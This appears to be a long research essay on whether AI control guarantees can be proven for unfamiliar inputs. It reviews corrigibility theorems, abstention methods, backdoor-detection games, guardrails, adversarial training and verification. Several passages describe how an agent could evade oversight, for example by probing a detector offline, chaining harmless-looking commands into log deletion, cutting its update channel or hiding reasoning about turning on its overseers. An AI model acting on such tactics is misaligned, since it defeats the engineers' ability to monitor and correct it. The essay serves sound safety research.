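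The forum discussion covered a stronger version of the claim, which its author called the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture". The conjecture is that if developers train an agent with a loss that correctly rewards aligned behaviour, any situation too unfamiliar for the agent to remain aligned will also be too unfamiliar for it to act intelligently. If this were true, every failure off the training distribution would be benign, and developers who trained an agent well would need to do almost nothing more to keep it under control.

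A reply defending Christiano's original claim rejected the conjecture outright. It argued that the machinery that runs in an unfamiliar situation must also have run in training, but that it may pursue a different goal in the new situation, even one unrelated to the loss. The conjecture's proposer had already suggested how this could happen. A situation that is unfamiliar to the whole agent may be familiar to its parts. A soldier who defects to another army doesn't forget how to fight. Similarly, the part of the repair agent that finds ways around a full disk could find ways around an engineer, even if the agent has never had a reason to use it that way.

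There is also reason to expect competence to last longer than good aims. If the agent has learned a false rule about disk sizes, its patches will fail, and it can notice this and correct the rule by itself. If it has learned to value passing tests slightly more than keeping its logs, nothing that happens in the server room will show it the mistake. Another participant in the discussion argued similarly that the ideas a model relies on to stay aligned may stop applying sooner than the ones that make it capable. The participant offered this as a doubt about Christiano's claim, but it is an objection to the conjecture, because Christiano's claim doesn't require alignment and competence to fail together.

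Christiano's claim is still useful to engineers who want to look inside the agent, because they can study the machinery on ordinary tickets instead of searching for parts that never run. According to the reply, there was very little hope of finding an arbitrary backdoor before seeing its trigger, and an ordinary malign failure should be easier to find than that. But the engineers still have to work out what the machinery would do under conditions they haven't observed, and the claim doesn't by itself support any conclusion about how the agent will behave.

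### Building control into the objective

Another response is to give the agent an objective and prove that resisting oversight never helps the agent achieve it. Nayebi (2025) does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* for a game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a human to approve the action, or shut itself off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores, which reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to wait.

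For example, let the weights be 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in that order, with a task score between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 10, so even with a lie, the largest possible side effect and the worst task result, the total is at least 10 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 2. Acting without approval scores −10, so the total is at most −10 + 4 + 1 = −5. An assistant that maximises the total therefore always waits. Nayebi proves this by showing that the expected total rises when any probability a policy gives to acting without approval is moved to waiting. The result covers every observation that has positive probability in the game, however unfamiliar it would be to a trained network.

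That is a theorem about a perfect maximiser of the correct scores. A real agent would have learned estimates of the scores and would maximise them imperfectly. Nayebi's second theorem allows for this. If the learned total is never wrong by more than ε_model, and the agent's expected total is within ε_ctrl of the best possible, then

probability of failure ≤ C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where a failure means acting without approval, shutting down unasked, lying or causing an avoidable irreversible effect. The constant C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above it is about 1.5, so errors of 0.01 of each kind give a limit of about 7%.

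The condition on ε_model applies to every history, meaning the full record of a round. This is much stronger than a limit on mean-squared error, which is how the paper's abstract describes it. Suppose the learned total is wrong by 20 on one history in a million and right on the rest. The mean-squared error is only 0.0004, but ε_model is 20, which makes the resulting limit useless. An agent that searches for high totals also has a reason to seek out a history on which the estimate is too high. The proof would still work if the estimate were accurate only on the histories that the agent and its corrected version would produce. But those histories depend on what the agent does after deployment, including on inputs that training never covered.

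The condition on ε_ctrl is also a strong assumption. Nayebi measures it with the true scores, so an agent that satisfies it is already close to the best possible behaviour, including on safety. In the example, this condition alone limits the probability of acting without approval or shutting down unasked to ε_ctrl/7, whatever the learned scores are. The condition is in effect a performance guarantee with a heavy penalty for violations.

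The limits weaken quickly over several rounds. Nayebi's third theorem covers agents that can create other agents, and its bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With ten rounds and a discount factor of 0.3, meaning each round counts 0.3 times as much as the one before, the factor is about 73,000. The errors would have to be tiny for the bound to be informative.

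*Corrigibility Transformation* needs less accuracy for one part of its result. The agent's reward is its own prediction, Q(s, a), of what action a would earn in situation s if rejecting updates were free, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts them. So accepting updates changes its reward by

[Q(s, a) + δ] − Q(s, a) = δ,

whatever the value of Q. The incentive to accept updates therefore holds in every situation, even if the agent has learned Q badly.

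This covers the choice to accept or reject an update, but not actions that stop the engineers from sending one. Suppose cutting the update channel reduces the agent's reward by 0.02 units. If Q is accurate, the agent has no reason to cut the channel, because it can reject updates without losing reward. If Q overestimates the value of cutting it by 0.03 units relative to leaving it alone, the agent has a reason to cut it. So wherever the agent could interfere, the error in Q's estimates has to be smaller than the reward lost by interfering, and the agent may never have met some of those situations in training. The paper also notes that the people who set up the channel must ensure that disrupting it reduces the agent's reward, since an action that blocks updates without doing so isn't strictly discouraged.

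Even if an objective is right everywhere, training may not produce a policy that maximises it everywhere. *Corrigibility Transformation* tested its construction in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent was supposed to disable an improper shutdown signal but leave the proper one working. It usually did so with the transformed reward and almost never with the alternatives. In the other, which involved an update to the agent's goal, a large bonus for accepting updates also worked well. The paper doesn't prove convergence, but argues that the agent should learn to accept updates early and keep doing so, since every action that accepts them earns the bonus. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how the trained policy generalises, which the theorem doesn't support.

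### Claims about every input without extrapolation

The control guarantee covers off-distribution inputs, but it does not require a theory of how learning generalises. A claim about generalisation is only one way to support a statement about inputs that nobody has tried.

Suppose the repair agent's network issues the command to stop logging only when the score

−4 + 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃

is above zero, and the network's design keeps the internal values h₁, h₂ and h₃ between 0 and 1. The score can never exceed −4 + 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the network never issues the command, on any ticket. This argument doesn't mention the training distribution. It would be just as good if someone had chosen the weights by rolling dice.

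The proof covers only one command, so the agent could still write a script that fills the disk or persuade an engineer to switch off the logs. To prove the whole guarantee, someone would have to define every violation in terms that a proof can use, then apply verification methods to a network of realistic size. The company would also need a new proof each time it retrained the agent.

Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. If one existed, it could be applied to an agent that runs a given computer program and violates corrigibility if the program stops. It could then decide whether any program eventually stops, which is known to be impossible. This rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about one particular network, such as the one above.

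So the four-step argument holds as long as its conclusion is about untried inputs and not about generalisation, except for an agent with so few possible inputs that engineers can safely try them all. Carlsmith says that developers need a mature science of how AI systems generalise. He is probably right about today's networks, because nobody has a proof to use instead. His most speculative option is to switch to a kind of AI whose workings people understand from the start because they designed them. Developers who did that might not need the science.

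People who rely on broader training do need a generalisation claim, that what the agent learned from fake opportunities will govern how it handles real ones. People who rely on a corrigible objective need a claim that what holds for the best policy under that objective also holds for the trained policy. Christiano's claim about trained machinery could help support either claim, because engineers can use it to choose which parts of the network to study, and someone writing a proof might use it to identify which parts matter.

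A proof can also depend on generalisation through its definitions. No one has defined resisting oversight in a form that a computer can check, so the company might train a second network to recognise violations and prove that the agent never does anything this network would flag. The proof would cover every ticket, but on unfamiliar tickets it would rule out only the violations that the second network could recognise, and that network also learned from examples.

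## Stopping or asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An idle agent never breaks the control guarantee. The company might therefore accept that it can't predict what its repair agent would do with unfamiliar tickets, and require only that the agent recognise such tickets and abstain, either by declining to act or by asking an engineer. The company would then have to rule out violations only on S, the set of inputs on which the agent acts.

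Someone still has to choose S. No live ticket is identical to an audited one, so S must also include similar tickets, but the training data don't determine which tickets are similar enough. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training, "safe" and "saferous" fit the training data equally well, even if E fails at deployment. An agent could abstain whenever the two labels disagree, but E could be almost any condition, such as the date being earlier than today's, and an agent that abstained for every such condition would never act again.

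Researchers therefore have to limit the rules that the system must consider before they can prove anything about abstention. In most of their methods, the system keeps several rules that fit the data, acts where those rules agree and abstains where they don't.

### Rejecting inputs on which good classifiers disagree

Suppose the company trains a classifier to label each command the agent proposes as harmless or harmful. The classifier may also decline to label a command, which then goes to an engineer. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved guarantees for such classifiers that hold even if an adversary chooses the test inputs.

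They assume that the correct labelling f belongs to a known class C of rules and stays the same after training. They measure the complexity of C by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that rules in C can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels the numbers in one interval harmful and all others harmless. Such rules can label any two numbers in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one, so d = 2.

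Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs n labelled examples from the training distribution P and n unlabelled examples from the new distribution Q. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that labels every training example correctly.
2. Search C for a classifier that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the unlabelled examples as possible.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
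4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining disagreements cover at most a share ε of the unlabelled examples.

The correct labelling f fits the training examples perfectly, so it is always a candidate in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the unlabelled examples without rejecting them, the search could have found f, and the algorithm would not have stopped. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final classifier wrongly labels at most 2ε of inputs from Q and rejects at most ε of inputs from P, where

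ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, ε is about 3.4%, so the classifier could mislabel almost 7% of the new commands. Without a shift, errors fall roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with an arbitrary shift, for some classes, no algorithm can get errors and rejections together below the order of √(d/n). The company can get fewer errors by allowing more rejections. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error rate of ε requires a rejection rate of d/(nε), so one error in a billion with 1% rejections would take about a trillion examples of each kind.

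The limit on rejections applies only to inputs from P. The rejection rate can be higher on Q than on P by as much as the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs under P and under Q. After the permission change, the share of tickets with credentials rises from one in 10,000 to all of them, a difference of 0.9999, so the guarantee would allow the classifier to send almost every command to an engineer.

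Goldwasser and colleagues also tested a variant of the algorithm on handwritten letters. The classifier had learned from lower-case letters only, and the variant rejected mostly capitals. In another test, a simulated spammer found images that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. A method that judges images one at a time can't counter this, because each image looks normal by itself, but the repeated images form a suspicious cluster in the unlabelled batch. The repair agent can't wait for a batch, because it has to act before tomorrow's tickets arrive. The company could run the algorithm every night on the day's commands. This would help against spam, but it would be too late if one of the commands had switched off the logs.

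### Testing for a shift before trusting a classifier

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner reject the whole test distribution instead of single inputs. The learner again gets labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples, and it either rejects or returns a classifier. If it returns one, with high probability the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε, whatever that distribution is. If there is no shift, the learner must accept with high probability. If there is a shift, even a harmless one, nothing limits how often it rejects.

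One of their methods computes the average of each input feature and of each product of up to k features, and rejects if any of these averages differs too much between training and test. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. The squared difference between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on averages of this kind. If those match, polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the test inputs.

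The method works for halfspaces, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, and for decision trees and shallow logical formulas. It also needs a convenient training distribution, such as independent random bits. Some other classes take too long to learn this way. For example, any such learner for convex sets needs time exponential in the number of features N, while ordinary learning needs time exponential only in about √N.

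The larger problem for control is that the test uses averages. If every feature is +1 or −1, one planted ticket in a million changes each average by at most two millionths. The test would almost certainly accept, and the guarantee would still hold, because it allows errors on a fraction ε of inputs.

### Imitating an engineer and asking when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) comes closer to a claim about every input. Its imitator needs no separate training period. It keeps a list of models of how a human demonstrator behaves and updates their weights whenever the human acts. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model with substantial weight. With the remaining probability, it asks the human to act instead.

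Suppose the repair agent has two such models of an engineer. For the current ticket, one model assigns probability 0.7 to patch A, 0.3 to patch B and 0 to switching off the logs. The other assigns 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The agent submits patch A with probability 0.5 and patch B with probability 0.3, never switches off the logs, and asks the engineer with probability 0.2.

As long as the agent is still considering the true model, its probability of taking any action can't exceed the engineer's. If the engineer would never switch off the logs, neither will the agent. Let w be the initial weight of the true model and α the setting that determines how much weight a model needs to stay in consideration. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the agent never stops considering the true model. If α is a thousandth of w, the agent has at least a 99.9% chance of never committing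 a violation, however unfamiliar its tickets become.

They also prove that the agent asks less and less often. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. But if w is one in a million, α one in a billion and A 100, this is about 2 × 10³⁶, so the theorem would allow the agent to ask at every step for longer than any company will exist. In practice it may do much better. In a toy example with about half a million models, an imitator recommended restaurants for a travel agency's clients. Over 20 runs it asked for help an average of 487 times in about 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

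The guarantee depends on the true model being on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will be somewhat wrong. The company would also have to estimate w to choose α. If the engineer has even a tiny chance of acting harmfully, the bound becomes much weaker. It then falls only with the cube of the logarithm of that chance, so with these numbers it is useless for any realistic probability.

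Other methods can also require limits on the possible models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without an irreparable mistake. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are recoverable, their algorithm's regret and rate of asking both approach zero over time.

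Other researchers apply caution to agents that pursue their own goals. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites proposals by Cohen and Hutter (2020) and Ebtekar and Cohen (2026). Even an ideal predictor must keep some uncertainty, and these proposals use it to discourage an agent from dangerous new actions.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Nobody can efficiently detect every planted backdoor by examining a model beforehand, but a monitor that checks each input as it arrives can also use the input itself. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game. An attacker chooses a distribution and a function f from a known class. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker writes a second function that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.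 A defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is again the VC dimension. It trains many new models, each on a small sample of the given function's outputs, and flags the input if most of the models disagree with the function on that input. The samples must be small enough that most contain none of the altered inputs. With d = 1,000 and ε one in a million, samples of 200,000 give the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning. This assumes a randomly chosen trigger, so an attacker who could choose the trigger might still win every time.

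A defender with realistic computing power does worse. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a circuit so that no such defender does noticeably better than chance. Decision trees are easier to defend, at least when inputs are uniformly random. An attacker has to build a very deep branch to single out one trigger, so the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input lands.

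Christiano and colleagues intended the game as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and later acts against its overseers. The Alignment Research Center, in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, warns that the voting defence probably won't work against such a model. The model would decide when to act by careful reasoning rather than at random, and fresh models trained in the same way might learn the same behaviour. A defence that examines the model's reasoning, as the depth check does in a simple way, seems more promising. Developers can also study the whole training process, which might reveal what is hidden in the finished network.

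### Bounding the harm of each action

A monitor could also estimate harm directly, without asking whether a situation is unfamiliar. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that considers many theories of the world and rejects an action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm. Let w(τ) be the current weight of theory τ, and g(τ) the probability of harm it gives to the proposed action. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ with the largest product w(τ)g(τ). If τ* is the true theory, then w(τ′)g(τ′) ≥ w(τ*)g(τ*), and so

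g(τ*) ≤ g(τ′) × w(τ′)/w(τ*).

Once the true theory has the largest weight given the data, the last ratio is at most 1, and g(τ′) is an upper limit on the real risk in every context.

Suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and give a command harm probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each weight by its harm probability gives 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009. The second product is the largest, so the guardrail uses the second theory's harm probability and puts the risk at 20%, although the weighted average is under 3%. If the third theory is true, the real risk is 90% and the 20% limit is too low. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent observations, the true theory eventually gets the largest weight, provided it started with some weight, but they don't say how soon. When observations depend on earlier ones, as they would for a working agent, the bounds they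 prove hold only with some probability, and requiring greater confidence generally makes the bounds looser.

The proof for independent observations also assumes that no two theories predict exactly the same observations. This excludes a pair like "safe" and "saferous", whose difference never appears in the data. The guardrail also has no guaranteed limit on how often it rejects actions. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio lists excessive caution among the open problems, along with the computing power needed to weigh so many theories.

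### The detector is also a trained system

In practice the company would train a neural network to approximate one of these methods, and that network could also fail on unfamiliar inputs. *DRAFT* (2026) tested AI judges that read records of agents' behaviour and decide whether it was safe. A judge fine-tuned in the usual way on one dataset gave almost every record the same verdict when tested on another dataset with different tools and attacks. The paper's own method, which separates extracting evidence from judging it, kept working, so a better design can help. Both methods did well when the new dataset closely resembled the old one, so a detector's good score on familiar data may not carry over to unfamiliar data.

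A learned detector can still be more reliable than the policy it guards. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to manage simulated diabetes. Policies that met their safety constraints in training often broke them on new patients. Filtering out unsafe actions with a learned model of the patient improved safety across eight training algorithms, and for strong algorithms it raised the time patients spent in the target glucose range by 13 to 14%. This may be because predicting a patient's response is easier than choosing the treatment. The study did not test the filter against a policy that was trying to get past it.

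Bengio worries that a capable agent might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose a company uses a detector to screen its repair agent's commands, and the detector misses one harmful command in 10,000. If the agent can predict which commands the detector will block, it can privately check 10,000 independent variations of a harmful command and has about a 63% chance of finding one that gets through. Otherwise, it has to submit the variations, and the engineers will see thousands of rejections. Relying on the agent to report its own uncertainty is worse, because an agent waiting for a chance to escape has a reason not to report it.

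The detector must also distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't. If it treats new dates as unfamiliar, it will stop the agent on every live ticket, but if it ignores dates, it will miss an agent that starts switching off its logs on a certain day. Developers who ignore dates are assuming that the agent's behaviour generalises, so that it acts the same on every date.

### Stopping halfway through a repair

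In the learning-theory results, abstaining means rejecting an input or asking a question, but stopping can itself cause damage. Suppose the repair agent gets a ticket to upgrade the logging program. With the engineers' permission, it shuts down the old version, then finds an unfamiliar error and stops. It has committed no violation, but logging will stay off until somebody notices. If it stops halfway through moving a database, customers may lose access or data.

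Asking for help works only if someone can answer in time. In the scheme by Cohen and colleagues, the human acts at the same step that the imitator asks, but an engineer may be asleep. *Learning When Not to Learn* covers agents without a mentor, but assumes that a safe fallback is always available. The company could create one by having the agent save a copy of the system before each change and by writing a short script that restores that copy. The script has to work in unfamiliar situations too, but engineers can inspect and test a short script far more thoroughly than a neural network. The script can't take back an email or a leaked password, so the agent would have to ask before doing anything that can't be undone.

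Frequent questions also wear people out. If the agent refers 3.4% of ten million tickets to engineers and each ticket takes ten minutes, the work comes to about 57,000 hours, a year of full-time work for nearly thirty engineers. Engineers under that pressure may approve requests without reading them. An attacker could also submit strange tickets to make the agent stop.

### Violations built from familiar steps

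A detector that checks one command at a time can miss a violation spread over several commands. On one ticket, the repair agent writes a script that empties a temporary folder. On another, it schedules the script to run every night. On a third, it moves the logs to that folder because their disk is full. Each step could be common in last year's tickets, but together they delete the logs every night. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes a similar problem with several agents, which may look safe when tested separately but produce an unsafe result when their decisions interact.

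Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula and an altered version that agree on every input except one, the trigger. On random inputs, every operation inside the altered formula receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked each operation separately for unusual combinations would therefore find nothing odd on the trigger. Rewriting the altered formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is true on the trigger but almost never on random inputs. The monitor has to find the right way to describe the computation before it can detect anything unusual.

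Checking whole sequences doesn't solve the problem by itself. With 1,000 common commands there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of twenty, so almost every long repair is a new sequence, and a detector that rejected new sequences would stop it. A guardrail that predicts harm can work even if the third step looks normal, but it needs a record of the first two steps and a theory that predicts what the script will do to the logs that night. If the agent leaves the last step to an engineer who happens to need disk space, the guardrail also has to predict what she will do.

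## From finding most faults to ruling out all of them

A monitor has to recognise each violation as it happens. The company could instead build an overseer that searches, before release, for tickets on which the repair agent would turn against the company's engineers. In Christiano's plan, an overseer that does this well only on average could still support a claim about every ticket.

### The indirect route

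Suppose the overseer misses an existing fault in 10% of its searches. Then 10% of the tests fail, but the agent might misbehave on only one in a trillion tickets.

If the searches are independent, the chance that all m of them miss an existing fault is 0.1^m, or one in a billion for nine searches. A search can do much better than an audit of random tickets because the overseer looks specifically for bad tickets, so it may not matter how rare they are.

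The full argument has five steps:

1. The overseer can recognise a malign act when it sees the input and the agent's response.
2. The search breaks down into subtasks that are "not too hard", meaning that some model which training could find does them well on average.
3. With continued training, the model inside the overseer does the subtasks about as well on average as that model would.
4. If the subtasks go well on average, so do the searches.
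5. So if the agent has a fault, repeated searches will find it, and if they keep finding nothing, it probably has none.

None of these steps requires the overseer to succeed on every input. But the searches may not be independent. Suppose the overseer can never find the faults in 1% of faulty agents, and finds the faults in the others 90% of the time in each search. Then at least 1% of faulty agents will pass, however often the company repeats the search.

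### Dai's third guarantee

Wei Dai gave an extreme example of this, an overseer that finds the faults of every agent except the one it is about to train. This overseer can satisfy both guarantees and still train an agent that breaks the control guarantee, so the argument that each cycle preserves both guarantees fails.

Dai thought the argument needed a third guarantee, that the overseer would detect any violation of the control guarantee by any agent in a class that includes all its successors. The overseer would also have to detect any violation of this third guarantee, because each new agent helps to form the next overseer. Otherwise, a well-behaved agent with a blind spot could pass the check and then let a malign successor through.

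Christiano replied that he wasn't averaging over a population of agents, since half the overseer's work is checking the agent currently in training. As training continues, the overseer checks the agent at step 0, then at step 1, and so on. A regret bound would apply to this sequence of tasks, even though the agent keeps changing.

Suppose each search scores 1 if it finds a ticket that triggers a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that if the current agent has a fault, some learnable model would find it in 90% of searches, and that the regret bound limits the overseer's total shortfall on this agent to 1,000 points. Each failed search adds 0.9 points to the expected shortfall, so the overseer can fail only about 1,111 times in a row. If the company stops training the agent and runs 1,200 searches without finding anything, either the agent has no fault or one of the assumptions is false.

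Dai asked why it would be enough for the overseer to be right about most agents, since an overseer who is right at 99% of several hundred steps could still let through a few malign agents. Christiano proposed freezing an agent that seems fine and then checking it for much longer, as in this example. He also expected that any agent would have some chance of behaving malignly on any given input, because of its internal randomness. Even a successful search therefore wouldn't bring the violation rate exactly to zero, and developers would probably have to combine several agents or make each step robust in some other way.

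### What "not too hard" assumes

The reply answers Dai's counterexample only if a learnable model could find the current agent's faults. Dai asked how anyone would know that such a model exists, since training might move the agent to a point where none does. Christiano agreed that whoever designs the search has to argue that it isn't too hard. He said that without that restriction, worst-case performance wouldn't be a frightening problem and ordinary adversarial training would probably work.

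He hoped to make the argument from two assumptions. The first is that machine learning is already good enough at certain concrete tasks whose difficulty doesn't grow as the models become more sophisticated. Developers can test this assumption. The second is that the AI can do something impactful in the world, and that the subtasks needed to do it safely aren't much harder.

That second assumption can fail badly for a search, because an agent can easily have a fault that is very hard to find. For example, an agent might misbehave only after it is given the factors of RSA-2048.

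Learning to search may also take too long. Dai pointed to a standard regret bound for learners that see only the score of the option they chose. A more general form is of order √(dT log H), where T is the number of attempts, H is the number of candidate models and d measures how many options the learner may have to try before it gets a useful signal. Christiano wasn't worried about an enormous H, because only its logarithm affects the bound. But with log H = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, the bound is uninformative for roughly the first billion searches.

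Christiano expected demonstrations to reduce d a great deal, since a learner that sees a good option each time doesn't have to guess. Demonstrations would help with kinds of fault that a stronger overseer already knows how to find, but there is nothing to demonstrate for a kind that nobody has ever found. Christiano thought developers could see in practice whether the learning was working, without a proof. Dai found this surprising and asked what would happen if a later change made the tasks harder to learn.

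### Adversarial training

The most direct way to search for faults is adversarial training. An adversary, which can be a person or another model, looks for inputs on which the agent fails. Developers add those inputs to the training data, retrain the agent and repeat the search. If the adversary finds nothing, developers can conclude that no fault exists only if they have reason to think the adversary would have found one with the effort it made.

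Christiano illustrated the difficulty by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The twentieth would then take about twelve days and the thirtieth about 34 years. With a thousand times as much computing power, the search would find only about ten more failures in the same time. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so deployment will expose kinds of failure that the adversary never found. Shah thought that an adversary with enough extra information might find all of them, but that a strong argument that it had done so was unlikely.

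Developers can make the adversary's job easier by giving it tools for looking inside the agent, or by counting an attack as successful if the agent merely thinks in a way that could lead to a violation elsewhere. They could also let the adversary alter some of the agent's internal values directly. But an adversary with too much freedom to alter these values can make any agent misbehave, so its successes would no longer show that the agent has a fault.

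### The injury-avoidance experiment

Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, ran an early test of adversarial training for this purpose. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set out to build a system with good average quality that also never fails catastrophically. Christiano had proposed the project. The system read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. Any fourth sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character counted as a catastrophe.

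A language model wrote the sentences, and a classifier rejected those it judged injurious. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which was small even at the time. The team first trained it on about 166,000 labelled examples from fan fiction. Contractors then wrote injurious examples that the classifier accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased them to produce more. In the last round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

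The team could set the filter to reject any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%. This discarded more than half of the proposed sentences, but human raters found the remaining ones about as good as unfiltered ones. On a test of 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the classifier missed two of the injurious examples both before any adversarial training and after all of it. The strict threshold explains much of this reliability. The test is too small to show whether adversarial training helped on ordinary inputs, since the best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss.

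Against deliberate attack, there was a measurable gain:

| Average time to find a failure | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the rewriting tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

Most of the failures that contractors found in the final classifier also occurred in the earlier ones, so the training probably hadn't created them. They also seemed somewhat less blatant. But at 26 minutes each, one contractor could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day, so the training was very far from ruling out failures.

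The team later decided that its first public account had been too positive. After the paper was published, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a plainly violent example that the final classifier accepted. The classifier had hardly learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' methods.

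These results are weak evidence about control in either direction. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence. This failure is benign, and a larger model would probably make it less often. The team concluded that future experiments should use catastrophes that take skill to cause, because a model could then avoid them by not trying. The team also thought that retraining after each small batch of attacks would force contractors to find new tactics.

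### Formal verification

Verification replaces the search for faults with a proof that no input makes the system misbehave. A correct proof covers even the inputs no adversary would think of, but it establishes only the property it states.

Christiano described proof as a contest with a more powerful adversary. The simplest proof that an agent is safe would show that it handles every possible ticket safely, but there are too many tickets to list. A shorter proof also considers attacks that no real ticket could produce and shows that even these fail. The earlier proof about the command that stops logging worked this way, since it covered every combination of the three internal values, including any that no ticket produces.

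If the score in that proof, −4 + 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃, began with −2 instead of −4, it could reach 0.5, and the proof would fail. The agent might still be safe, because perhaps no ticket can set h₁ and h₃ to 1 while keeping h₂ at 0. Proving this would require analysing how the network computes the three values, which quickly becomes unmanageable in a large network. Developers could make a crude proof more likely to succeed by training the agent to satisfy the property with a wide margin.

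Even with unlimited computing power, the company would need a specification, a precise statement of what the agent must never do. Christiano thought this looked like the more serious obstacle. One of his suggestions was to use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification and prove that a fast agent never does anything the slow model would rate as unacceptable. Another was to start with an overseer so simple that people can trust a model of it, then use each verified model to help specify the next. He found none of his suggestions satisfactory alone.

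Shah objected that most verification methods consult the specification constantly, which would be very slow if each check meant running a slow overseer. He expected a worst-case guarantee to require far more checks than training the agent does. Christiano answered that this might not hold if the property is easy to satisfy and the agent's task is hard. For instance, if almost any agent has a safe neighbour, verification might add little to the total work. Shah agreed that the amount of work wasn't always impractical.

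AI has since made one part of the work, formal proof, much easier. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the frontier models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in this area. Nobody has to trust a model's proof, because a separate program, the proof checker, rejects it if any step is wrong. But the checker can't detect a mistake in the statement being proved. Suppose a model writes a backup script and proves that it copies every log entry before deleting the original. If the company forgot to require that the copies go to a different machine, the logs are still at risk even though the proof is correct.

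Writing good specifications still takes a lot of work. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies this as the basic limit on the use of verification, and observes that the usual tools offer little help in judging whether a specification captures what people meant. For control, the company has no finished definition of resisting oversight to check a specification against.

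Much of the recent work on agents also checks their plans and actions rather than the networks that choose them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes monitors that check each rule in milliseconds while an agent runs, methods that verify a planned workflow before it starts, and monitors that warn of a violation tens of seconds ahead. These could stop the repair agent from switching off its logs, but they don't show that it wouldn't try. According to the survey, translating ordinary language into formal rules and checking large systems are still open problems.

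*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) uses formal language theory to predict what particular network designs can and can't do. An automaton is a simple machine that moves between states according to fixed rules, so it is much easier to analyse than a language model. But a proof about an automaton applies to the repair agent only if someone also shows that the two behave alike on every ticket that matters.

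### Inspecting the agent's internals

Engineers can also look for the computation behind a violation instead of the ticket that triggers it. They might find an internal signal that becomes active when the agent has access to its logs, then test whether that signal influences the commands it chooses. The computation behind a malign failure probably also runs during training, so engineers may be able to find it using only ordinary tickets.

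If an inspection finds no sign of a malign computation, engineers can conclude that there is none only if they know that their tools account for everything that can affect the agent's behaviour. A critic of Christiano's plan imagined an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do and 1% on working out when to turn on its overseers. The critic argued that there are so many ways to hide the 1% that only a complete understanding of the agent would reveal it. That may be too pessimistic if the hidden thinking has to interact with the rest, but engineers who can explain 95% of a network could still miss it.

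Christiano thought that people would probably need AI help to understand an agent much more capable than they are, so inspection would again depend on an overseer's performance. Like Carlsmith, he saw a danger in training against the tools that detect faults, since this might remove the faults that people can understand and leave others. He wrote that a developer that isn't confident in its tools and finds one potentially catastrophic fault should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

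### Measuring how often auditors succeed

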